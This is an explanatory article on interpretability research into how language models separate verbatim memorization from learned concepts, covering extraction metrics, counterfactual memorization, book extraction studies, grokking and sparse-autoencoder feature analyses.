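# Telling learned concepts from memorized text inside neural networks

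## What is the difference between learning a concept and memorizing wording?

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. After training, they can reproduce some of that text word for word. They can also restate it in other words and work out answers that don't appear in it. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers and operations inside a network as well as its outputs. One open question in the field is whether reciting and understanding use different parts of the network.

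A model may have learned several different things about the opening of the Gettysburg Address, "Four score and seven years ago". It may have stored the words as a string, so that the first few trigger the next few. It may have stored the fact that Abraham Lincoln spoke them at Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, in 1863. Or it may be able to calculate the year they refer to. A score is twenty, so the phrase means 4 × 20 + 7 = 87 years, and 87 years before 1863 is 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence. People can have one of these without the others, as when schoolchildren recite the speech without knowing what a score is.

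The surface form of a text is its exact sequence of words, as opposed to what they say. Verbatim memorization is a model's ability, acquired in training, to reproduce a particular passage exactly or almost exactly. An abstract function is a computation or meaning that a model applies across many wordings and inputs, such as addition. Facts have something in common with both, since a fact about Lincoln is as particular as a quotation, but anyone who knows it can put it in many ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information" that stays the same across contexts. The fact about Lincoln and addition both fit that definition, while an exact string of words hardly does.

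A single right answer rarely shows whether a model has learned a concept or memorized wording. Web pages that explain the Gettysburg Address also explain that "four score and seven" means 87, so a model that answers "87" may only be repeating one of them. "Six score and three" would be a better question, since few pages state that it means 123.

Recitation is ambiguous too, because a recited passage may not trace back to one stored copy. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) gave the open model OLMo-2-7B the words "Four score and seven years ago, our fathers", and the model continued the Gettysburg Address as far as "can long endure". The paper then estimated which training documents had most influenced that output. The top two were an article in which historians reflect on the address and a partisan piece about a US government shutdown, and the excerpts the paper prints from them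 quote none of the speech. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) ran a similar analysis on a 52-billion-parameter model and found that the most influential document did contain the recited sentences. The two studies used different models and estimation methods, so the contrast between their results is only weak evidence.

Better evidence that memorizing text and learning facts can happen separately comes from training on invented material. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts and other documents about events that never happened, so no model could have known the facts beforehand. They then trained existing Llama and Gemma models on these documents. When the fiction made up 5 percent of the training mix, the models learned to reproduce documents word for word and also got better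 at answering questions about the events. At 50 or 100 percent, they seemed to memorize only the wording, with no visible period of more general learning. Bare lists of the facts improved the answers least, and varied documents did better. The researchers caution that some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the fictional material in general rather than knowledge of individual facts.

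They also describe a mixed case, stylistic memorization, in which a model keeps the style of a training text but changes the content. Dagli and colleagues give an example. OLMo-2-7B wrote a proof that √2 is irrational with the right structure but faulty algebra, and their method traced it to training documents that prove √3 and the cube root of 3 are irrational. The wording was new but the reasoning was unsound, so the proof fits neither verbatim memorization nor correct use of a learned concept.

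Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorization, comprehension and reasoning in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. By their definitions, memorization survives only small changes of wording, while comprehension survives paraphrase. They reserve "reasoning" for a search in which the number of steps depends on the problem, a standard so strict that computing 4 × 20 + 7 would probably not meet it. They also point out that the same correct answer can move from one category to another. A model that has seen only three school mathematics problems may have to work out the fourth, but after seeing ten thousand it may complete the next from habit.

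The distinction matters legally because copyright protects the way a work expresses its ideas, but not the ideas or facts themselves. Unlike Lincoln's speech, most newspaper articles and pop songs are still under copyright, and a model that holds only the facts in an article is in a different legal position from one that holds its sentences. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it included an exhibit that, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, showed GPT-4 reproducing long stretches of its articles from their opening sentences. Courts have since begun to consider whether a model itself contains a copy. According to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026), a central question in a Munich case against the music generator Suno was whether the AI stores the songs. The court decided that it does, according to The Freelance's *German court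 finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, so "photoperiodism" might be split into several tokens. During training, the network predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. This procedure can reinforce both understanding and rote memorization. On a web page about Lincoln, for example, memorized wording, a fact and a calculation might all help predict the next word, so training can reinforce all three.

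Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are temporary numbers the network computes for each input. Whatever a model retains of the Gettysburg Address must be in its weights, but researchers often observe activations and infer what the weights store.

Each token position carries a long list of activations, the residual stream, from the bottom of the network to the top. A layer does not replace this list. It adds to it, first through attention heads and then through an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after a layer is

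stream after = stream before + attention output + MLP output

Because the stream at any depth is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to it.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then copies a mixture of their information in those proportions. Two heads can together continue the sequence A B C A B with C. One marks each token with its predecessor, and the other finds the token that followed B last time. This kind of copying doesn't require memory of the training data, because the text to copy is already in the prompt.

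The MLP works on each position separately. If h is the stream at that position, the MLP adds W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ to the stream. Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, which in the original design sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the neurons. Each neuron responds when the stream matches the pattern in its row of W₁, and then adds its column of W₂. Researchers therefore often describe the MLP as a key-value store, with the row as key and the column as value, and it is a natural place to look for stored facts or sentences.

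Many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated, which makes them harder to interpret. This may happen because the network represents more properties than it has neurons, though Barez and colleagues stress that this explanation is still a hypothesis. Much recent work therefore looks for features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to an identifiable property. A feature may involve many neurons.

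### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. A powerful enough probe can also find patterns in noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better it does on the real ones.

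Ablation means switching a component off, by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and observing what the model can no longer do. If the model loses an ability, that suggests it was relying on the component. But ablation can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, so some of the damage may come from that unusual state. Ablation also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of information a component might handle. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations for the prompt "The Colosseum is in" carry the landmark, the language of the sentence, and the kind of statement it makes. Ablation will detect a component that matters to any of these.

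Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the first prompt, runs the second for comparison, then runs the second again with one saved activation pasted in. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation contained enough information to distinguish the landmarks.

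Patching activations from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives a wrong one tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the right answer. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the activations being replaced were necessary for it.

The choice of prompts also matters, because a patch can only locate what differs between them. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre isolates the landmark, and asking the question in Italian isolates the language. For Lincoln's sentence, one might patch first from "Eighty-seven years ago our fathers", which changes the wording but not the number, and then from "Three score and seven years ago our fathers", which changes the number by replacing one word. Components that matter only in the second experiment would be candidates for computing the sum, though their role on other prompts would need separate testing.

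### Four tests of a claimed separation

Four questions are worth asking about any claim to have found the part of a model that holds memorized text. Barez and colleagues give measures that fit the last three.

- Is the component selective for memorized text? It should be more active on passages the model can recite than on comparable passages it cannot.
- Is it causally needed for reciting them? One can take the model's score with the component knocked out, divide by the score with it intact, and subtract the result from one. Zero means that nothing was lost. Knocking out random components of the same size gives a baseline.
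- Does its response survive rewording? Here the answer sorts components and does not pass or fail them. One that is tied to surface form should go quiet when the words change, and one that is tied to meaning should not. The survey's measure is 1 if knocking out the component has the same effect on every paraphrase, and falls as the effects vary.
- Does removing it leave other abilities intact? The measure is the size of the effect on recitation as a share of the effects on recitation and a set of control tasks together.

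The last test is stronger when run in both directions. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that disrupting the circuits for either factual recall or reasoning should leave the other ability intact. If this holds in only one direction, the two abilities may still share most of their parts, with one being easier to disrupt.

The four tests can disagree about the same component, as in a made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. First an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", then a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". The model can't complete the phrase without the head, so the head is necessary. But a head that copies the previous word forward would presumably do so for any text, so it would not be selective for memorized phrases, and removing it would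 also damage much of what the model does with other text.

Conversely, a component can be selective and contribute to the network's output, yet look dispensable under ablation because other components compensate for its loss. Researchers have switched off an attention head and found other heads taking over its usual job, in one study making up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

Patching can also mislead. If an answer depends on two components jointly, restoring either one alone does nothing, even though both carry information the answer needs. *PatchLens* is therefore too quick to conclude from an unchanged output that the relevant information lay elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda advise matching the direction of the patch to the arrangement of the components, using removal to find parts that must work together and restoration to find parts that can substitute for each other. Barez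 and colleagues report that, in practice, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

Rewording poses the biggest problem for any neat division between wording and meaning. Many models can recite the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, in which Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive are proud to be "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The Stanford AI Lab post reports that the same ending follows when the prompt names Mr and Mrs Weasley instead, or moves a family called Slytherin to number twenty-one. The output is verbatim, but the idea of a household from those books partly triggers it. A component needed for this recitation could therefore keep responding when the prompt is paraphrased, and the rewording test would classify it as representing meaning.

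Whether removal appears to have worked can depend on the prompt. The same researchers applied three methods for making a model forget to 90 memorized passages. In one example, the treated model no longer continued a Shakespeare sonnet from its opening lines, but it did continue the poem when the prompt ran a few lines further in.

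## How can outputs show that a passage is stored?

To find the parts of a model that hold memorized text, researchers first need a list of passages the model has memorized. They usually make one by extraction, which means giving the model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the rest. This requires access to the training data, so much of the work uses open models such as GPT-Neo and Pythia, which were trained on a public collection of text called the Pile.

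Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, set out a definition that many later studies have adopted. Take a training passage made up of a prefix of k tokens and a suffix. The passage is k-extractable from a model f if

f(prefix) = suffix

Here f(prefix) means the text the model produces under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable with four words of context only if the model continues "My phone number is" with every digit correct. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) adds a softer measure, the share of the suffix's tokens that the model gets right, so 24 correct tokens out of 32 give a score of 0.75.

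Carlini and colleagues estimated that a single graphics processor would need more than 30 years to test a six-billion-parameter model on the whole Pile, so they tested samples of it. A public list covers all of Pythia's training samples that pass the test with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix, and other groups have reused it.

A model may have stored a passage that it fails to recite from a short prompt. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues weighted towards repeated text, a six-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450. The selectivity test compares passages a model can recite with passages it cannot, so if the prompts are short, some memorized passages will be counted as unmemorized.

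### The chance of reciting a passage

Greedy decoding can also miss stored passages. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) describe a passage that Pythia 12B continued correctly for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. When the model instead sampled from its more probable tokens, as chatbots usually do, it had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole suffix.

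That chance is a product. If qᵢ is the probability of the i-th suffix token, given the prefix and the correct tokens before it, then the probability of the whole suffix is

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

A long passage can have a low probability even when the model is confident of each token. Fifty tokens at 90 percent each give 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For the Pythia passage, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 83 percent, and 14 attempts would bring it above 90. These probabilities can be calculated without making the attempts, because one pass through the model gives all the qᵢ.

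Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of 10,000 emails from Pythia 2.8B. The emails came from the Enron collection, part of the Pile. The probabilistic rate rose to a ceiling of 9.04 percent as the researchers allowed more attempts. With so many attempts, some matches might be luck, so they ran the same calculation on emails from outside the training data. Given 500,000 attempts, 4.4 percent of the training emails had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing, against 0.3 percent of the unseen ones, so luck explains little of the difference. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted less.

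### Text that a model can complete without having stored it

Extraction tests also produce false positives. Carlini and colleagues gave prompts from the Pile to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 still completed about 6 percent of them correctly, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the Pile. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens, and common phrases.

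A model can pass the extraction test on a passage it hasn't stored. Suppose a training file contains "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" and continues in the same way. Both numbers in each pair go up by one (the second is in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation programmers use). A model that has learned to count in both notations can work out "26: 0xf4" and everything after it. The sequence has only one sensible continuation, so the output will match the file exactly even if the model retained nothing from it. One could check whether the model can count this way by starting at numbers that appear in no training document.

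In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the public list of passages memorized by the Pythia models into three categories. "Recitation" covers passages that occur at least six times in the training data, such as software licences, Bible verses and web-page boilerplate. "Reconstruction" covers sequences that repeat or count upwards. "Recollection" covers the remaining passages, which are rare in the training data and follow neither of those patterns.

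Recitation made up most of the memorized passages at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49 percent of memorized passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34 percent in the 12-billion-parameter one, while reconstruction barely increased. That makes sense if small models can already count and repeat, and larger ones can mainly store more rare text.

The researchers also trained simple statistical models to predict which passages Pythia would memorize. Modeling the three groups separately gave better predictions overall than modeling them together, although precision was low for recollection. Extra copies made rare text more likely to be memorized, but hardly mattered once a passage had more than five. An unusual prefix also made memorization more likely, except in reconstruction. They think this is because an unusual prefix tends to have only one continuation, and so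 works like an index entry for it.

The sorting rules are rough. Much of the recollected prose was legal or religious text, which one would expect to be common, and the researchers suspect that Pythia had memorized small differences between versions. Much of the recollected code followed patterns that the rules for detecting counting and repetition missed. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) has since tried other groupings, including some with a separate class for guesses.

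Which passages are on a list of memorized text can determine the result of an interpretability experiment. The pair of attention heads that continues A B C A B with C can also continue "Go Go Go" by copying from the prompt. If the list contains many repeating sequences, switching off those heads will look like erasing memories.

### Training with and without a passage

A more direct approach is to ask what the model would have done if it had never seen the passage. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training document x as

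mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. If accuracy on a news report is 70 percent for models trained on it and 40 percent for models not trained on it, the report's score is the difference, 0.30. A counting sequence that both groups complete perfectly scores zero.

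Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any one document, and about 300 did not. Each document's score was how much more accurately the first group predicted its text than the second. An old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Notices about stock options, which follow a template with only the company and the prices changed, scored about 0.04. Very difficult documents also scored low, because even the models that trained on them had failed to learn them.

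This is the cleanest of the definitions, but it requires training hundreds of copies of a model, which is infeasible for large ones. It is also misleading for widely copied text such as the Gettysburg Address. Removing one web page that quotes the speech leaves many others, so each page would score close to zero even though the model can recite every word. Testing whether a model has stored such text requires removing all the copies.

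Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and collected about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it completed word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40 percent of the deleted passages, depending on the conditions.

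The researchers searched the original training data for a random selection of the surviving 40 percent and found near-duplicates of every passage. The new model had still learned the wording from slightly different copies, so the 40 percent doesn't measure generalization. After the researchers deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, about 1 percent of the passages survived, and these were more often real patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

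*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no retraining. It is the probability of a suffix after its own prefix, divided by the suffix's average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If "John Doe" has a probability of 0.6 after "The murder was committed by" and 0.2 after random prefixes (figures invented for illustration), the ratio is only 3, and the high probability reflects how common the phrase is. A phone number might have a ratio in the millions. On 50 test cases, the measure had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that earlier methods would label memorized did not meet the new criterion.

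They conclude that those sequences are consistent with "statistical commonality". That seems right about the link between a prefix and its suffix, but it doesn't rule out that the model stores fixed wording. "United States of America" is common after all sorts of prefixes, and no rule of grammar generates it, so a model has to learn that string from its training data.

### Memorization measured in bits

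*How much can language models memorize?*, which Morris and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, treats memorization as a quantity of information. The method rests on a link between prediction and compression: a predictor that assigns a text the probability P can encode it in −log₂ P bits, so better predictions give shorter codes. Some of the saving comes from knowing the language in general. To remove that part, the researchers compare against a reference model that stands for general knowledge of such text:

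unintended memorization = bits needed with the reference model alone − bits needed when the trained model is available too

Suppose a 50-token passage takes 150 bits to encode with the reference model and 10 bits with the help of the trained model. The trained model then holds 140 bits about that particular passage. Its general knowledge of how such text is produced counts as generalization.

To estimate a model's total capacity, the researchers trained on random data, which contain nothing general to learn, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode the data must come from memorization. As the data set grows, the total number of bits saved rises and then levels off at the estimated capacity. For GPT-style models, this was about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes.

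When trained on ordinary text, the models memorized until their capacity was full. As the amount of data grew beyond that point, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. A plausible reason is that limited capacity is better used on a pattern that improves prediction across thousands of documents than on a passage that improves prediction on only one.

Other studies have found figures lower than 3.6. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with small transformers and random labels, and got 0.78 bits per parameter. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) counted facts such as the capital of the United States instead of random strings, and got 2 bits per parameter. The three figures come from different models and kinds of content, so subtracting one from another wouldn't show how much of a model's capacity is used for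 wording and how much for facts.

### Books in open-weight models

An average over a data set can hide a lot about individual works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, using 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. They counted a suffix as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing it from the prefix. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

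For most books and most models, coverage was close to zero. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random sequences from Books3, the collection of pirated books that contains the 200 titles. But its coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book was about 96 percent, and it had memorized effectively all of *1984*. The figures below show how coverage falls as the required probability rises. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta.

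| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three of these models trained on Books3, so knowing that a book was in the training data doesn't help much in predicting whether a model can recite it. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences either. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, but about 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B, though Qwen and DeepSeek may not have trained on the whole book.

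Prompt length makes a large difference here too. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. In the most extreme case, the researchers gave the model the first few words of *Harry Potter*, then fed it only its own output and chapter headings that their program inserted. It produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

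Control tests make chance an unlikely explanation for extracted text. The researchers tested Llama models on books published after the training cutoff. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on titles from Books3. Neither test extracted any distinctive text except copyright notices and famous quotations, which had probably appeared elsewhere in the training data.

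### A different objective or a different probe

All these tests run from left to right, as does most training. Fill-in-the-middle training, which is common for coding models, rearranges documents so that the model is given the text before and after a gap and then predicts the missing text. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two three-billion-parameter models on the same web pages and book excerpts, one from left to right and the other with fill-in-the-middle. Each excerpt appeared between 1 and 128 times. The two models did almost equally well on eight standard benchmarks.

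Whether the left-to-right model or the fill-in-the-middle model had memorized more depended on the test. The left-to-right model produced exact 32-token continuations 3,279 times, compared with 2,230 for the fill-in-the-middle model. On a looser measure of overlap with the original, the fill-in-the-middle model scored slightly higher. It also produced more exact continuations of the excerpts that appeared 128 times, but the longer the required continuation, the more repetitions it needed to overtake the other model. Neither model memorized much without repetition, which is consistent with earlier work by Huang and colleagues.

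The position of the context also mattered. The researchers gave the fill-in-the-middle model 100 tokens from around a gap and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each token. Perplexity was about 60 when all the context came after the gap and 28 when it all came before. A list built from one kind of probe would therefore leave out passages that another would find. Diffusion language models don't have to write from left to right, so *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies together the probabilities that the tokens have at the steps where the model fills them in.

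### What the output leaves open

If a model recites a long and distinctive passage that isn't in its prompt, the information must be in its weights, but the recitation doesn't show what form it takes there. Liu and colleagues further trained models on damaged copies of recent texts, which one group of models had never seen and another almost certainly hadn't. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, choosing different positions each time. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then write out the original word for word, although no single copy was intact and the model had to put the text together from fragments. Someone who saw only the recitation couldn't tell this model from one trained on clean copies.

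Researchers who agree about the outputs can therefore still describe the weights differently. Hayes and colleagues write that models don't contain "bitwise or code-wise copies" of their training data. Cooper and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the earlier paper, write that memorized text is "encoded in some form" in the weights. Both descriptions fit every result above. The 140 bits in the earlier example could be stored in a few neurons that respond to nothing else, or spread across thousands of weights that the model also uses for grammar, facts and other passages. The model could recite the passage identically in either case.

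## What do representations of abstract function look like inside a network?

For a few simple tasks, researchers have been able to read a network's method from its weights. The most complete example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which describes a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 30 = 17. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. A network that had only memorized those answers would fail on the rest, so testing it on the remaining sums shows whether it learned a rule.

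### Adding by turning a circle

The trained network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency k, and on each circle the number a has the angle

360° × k × a / 113

The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine. As a runs from 0 to 112, both values rise and fall k times, so each number corresponds to a point on a set of waves.

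The attention heads and the MLP then add the angles. From the sines and cosines of two angles x and y, they compute a close approximation of

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Finally, the output weights compare the resulting angle with the angle of every possible answer c. The score for c is the cosine of the difference, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the angles match.

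At frequency 14, leaving out whole turns, 100 sits at 140° and 30 sits at 258°. Their sum is 398°, which is 38° past a full turn, the position of 17. A single circle barely separates 17 from 25, which sits at 35° and scores 0.998 against 17's score of 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, 25 scores about 1.4, and 18 scores about −2.

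The researchers checked this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the other components had been making its outputs slightly worse. Few claims in interpretability have evidence this good, since the network depends on these frequencies and almost nothing else, and uses them correctly on sums it never saw in training.

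### A rule and stored answers in the same network

The network did not use this method at first. Early in training, it got every training sum right but most others wrong. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could go back and track the rule separately from the stored answers. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, so it measures how well the rule works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums with those five frequencies removed from the output. Stored answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five frequencies should raise the loss only slightly in a network that relies on memory.

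| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the network was building the rule and depending less and less on stored answers, but its outputs barely changed, so anyone testing its accuracy would have concluded that it was only memorizing. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorized solution at this stage as "noise" that hampers the general one. Accuracy improved suddenly when the network lost the stored answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, because the rule needs less total weight than the table of answers. Without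 weight decay or something similar, their networks never grokked.

So a rule and stored answers can coexist in the same weights, and researchers can measure them separately. This was possible here because they already had a formula for the rule. They removed the rule and counted the answers the network still got right as stored, but did not locate the weights that held any particular sum. Language has no such formula, so attempts to divide a language model's weights use an indirect signal such as loss curvature.

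### Storing examples or storing features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied how the amount of training data changes what a network represents. Their toy network takes a list of 10,000 numbers, x, squeezes it into two numbers, h, and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of x stands for a property that an input may have, and a typical input has about ten. Since h is two numbers, it can be plotted as a point. Each property also has a point, given by its column of W, so the researchers could plot the properties and the training examples and see which of them the network had arranged in an orderly way.

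When the network is trained on few examples, the properties form a messy scatter, but the examples sit at the corners of a regular polygon, such as a decagon for ten examples. The network can then rebuild each example from its corner, but it has learned little that would help with a new input. With enough data, five of the properties form a pentagon and the network largely ignores the others. With an amount of data between these extremes, the arrangement is hard to interpret, and adding more data can make the network worse on new inputs before it gets better, a pattern known as double descent.

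To put a number on this, the researchers calculated how much of the space each item has to itself:

D(v) = |v|² ÷ Σⱼ (v̂ · vⱼ)²

Here v is the item's point, v̂ is the same point scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all items of the same type. With ten examples in two dimensions, each example scores 2/10, while the properties score close to zero. With plenty of data, the five properties in the pentagon score high instead.

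Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the result, though his networks needed about 20,000 examples to learn general properties, compared with about 5,000 in the original. He found that networks began to learn these properties once each had appeared roughly ten times. He also repeated one example in a set of 30,000, and two or three copies made no difference. With five copies, the network represented that example alongside four general properties and no longer represented the fifth. Repetition has a similar effect in language models, so the toy network may reproduce something that happens in real ones.

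It also suggests why the two kinds of content could be hard to separate in a large model. The repeated example and the four properties are points in the same plane, produced by the same table of weights. One can tell that a point is a memory only by comparing it with the training data. Henighan and colleagues expect the simple version of their theory, in which memorization just means having features for individual examples, to be "overly simplistic".

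### Features shared between languages

In a language model nobody knows the properties in advance, so researchers have to search for them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, it turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f and then back into an approximation x̂:

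f = τ(A(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

A and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and τ sets weak values to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training makes x̂ resemble x while keeping most of f at zero. One set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models has 16,384 features per layer, of which 10 to 20 are typically active at a time. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.

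In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a related tool to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The tool has 30 million features, which learn to reproduce what the model's MLP layers do. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others. They treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the real model.

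In one experiment they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts looked much alike. One group of features represented smallness, another represented the operation of taking an opposite, and a third tracked the language of the prompt. The researchers could replace each group separately:

- When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
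- When they replaced the smallness features with features for heat, again from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- When they replaced the language features, it gave the same answer in another language.

This fits the definition of an abstract function well, since the same features help find opposites in three languages and for more than one word. However, the "synonym" features had to be about four times their natural strength before the answer changed. Of 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. English also seemed to be the default, because the shared features for "large" often had stronger connections to English words than to words in the other languages.

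An addition example in the same paper complicates the contrast between memorizing and computing. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the answer and works out the last digit separately. For the last digit, it uses a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues say the model has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers. But the feature also responds where nobody wrote a sum, such as in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model changed the year to 1998. The same feature works in spreadsheets and astronomical records, so the table entry is memorized in one sense but isn't tied to any surface form.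 The citation also shows that a model may calculate part of a text that it seems to recite.

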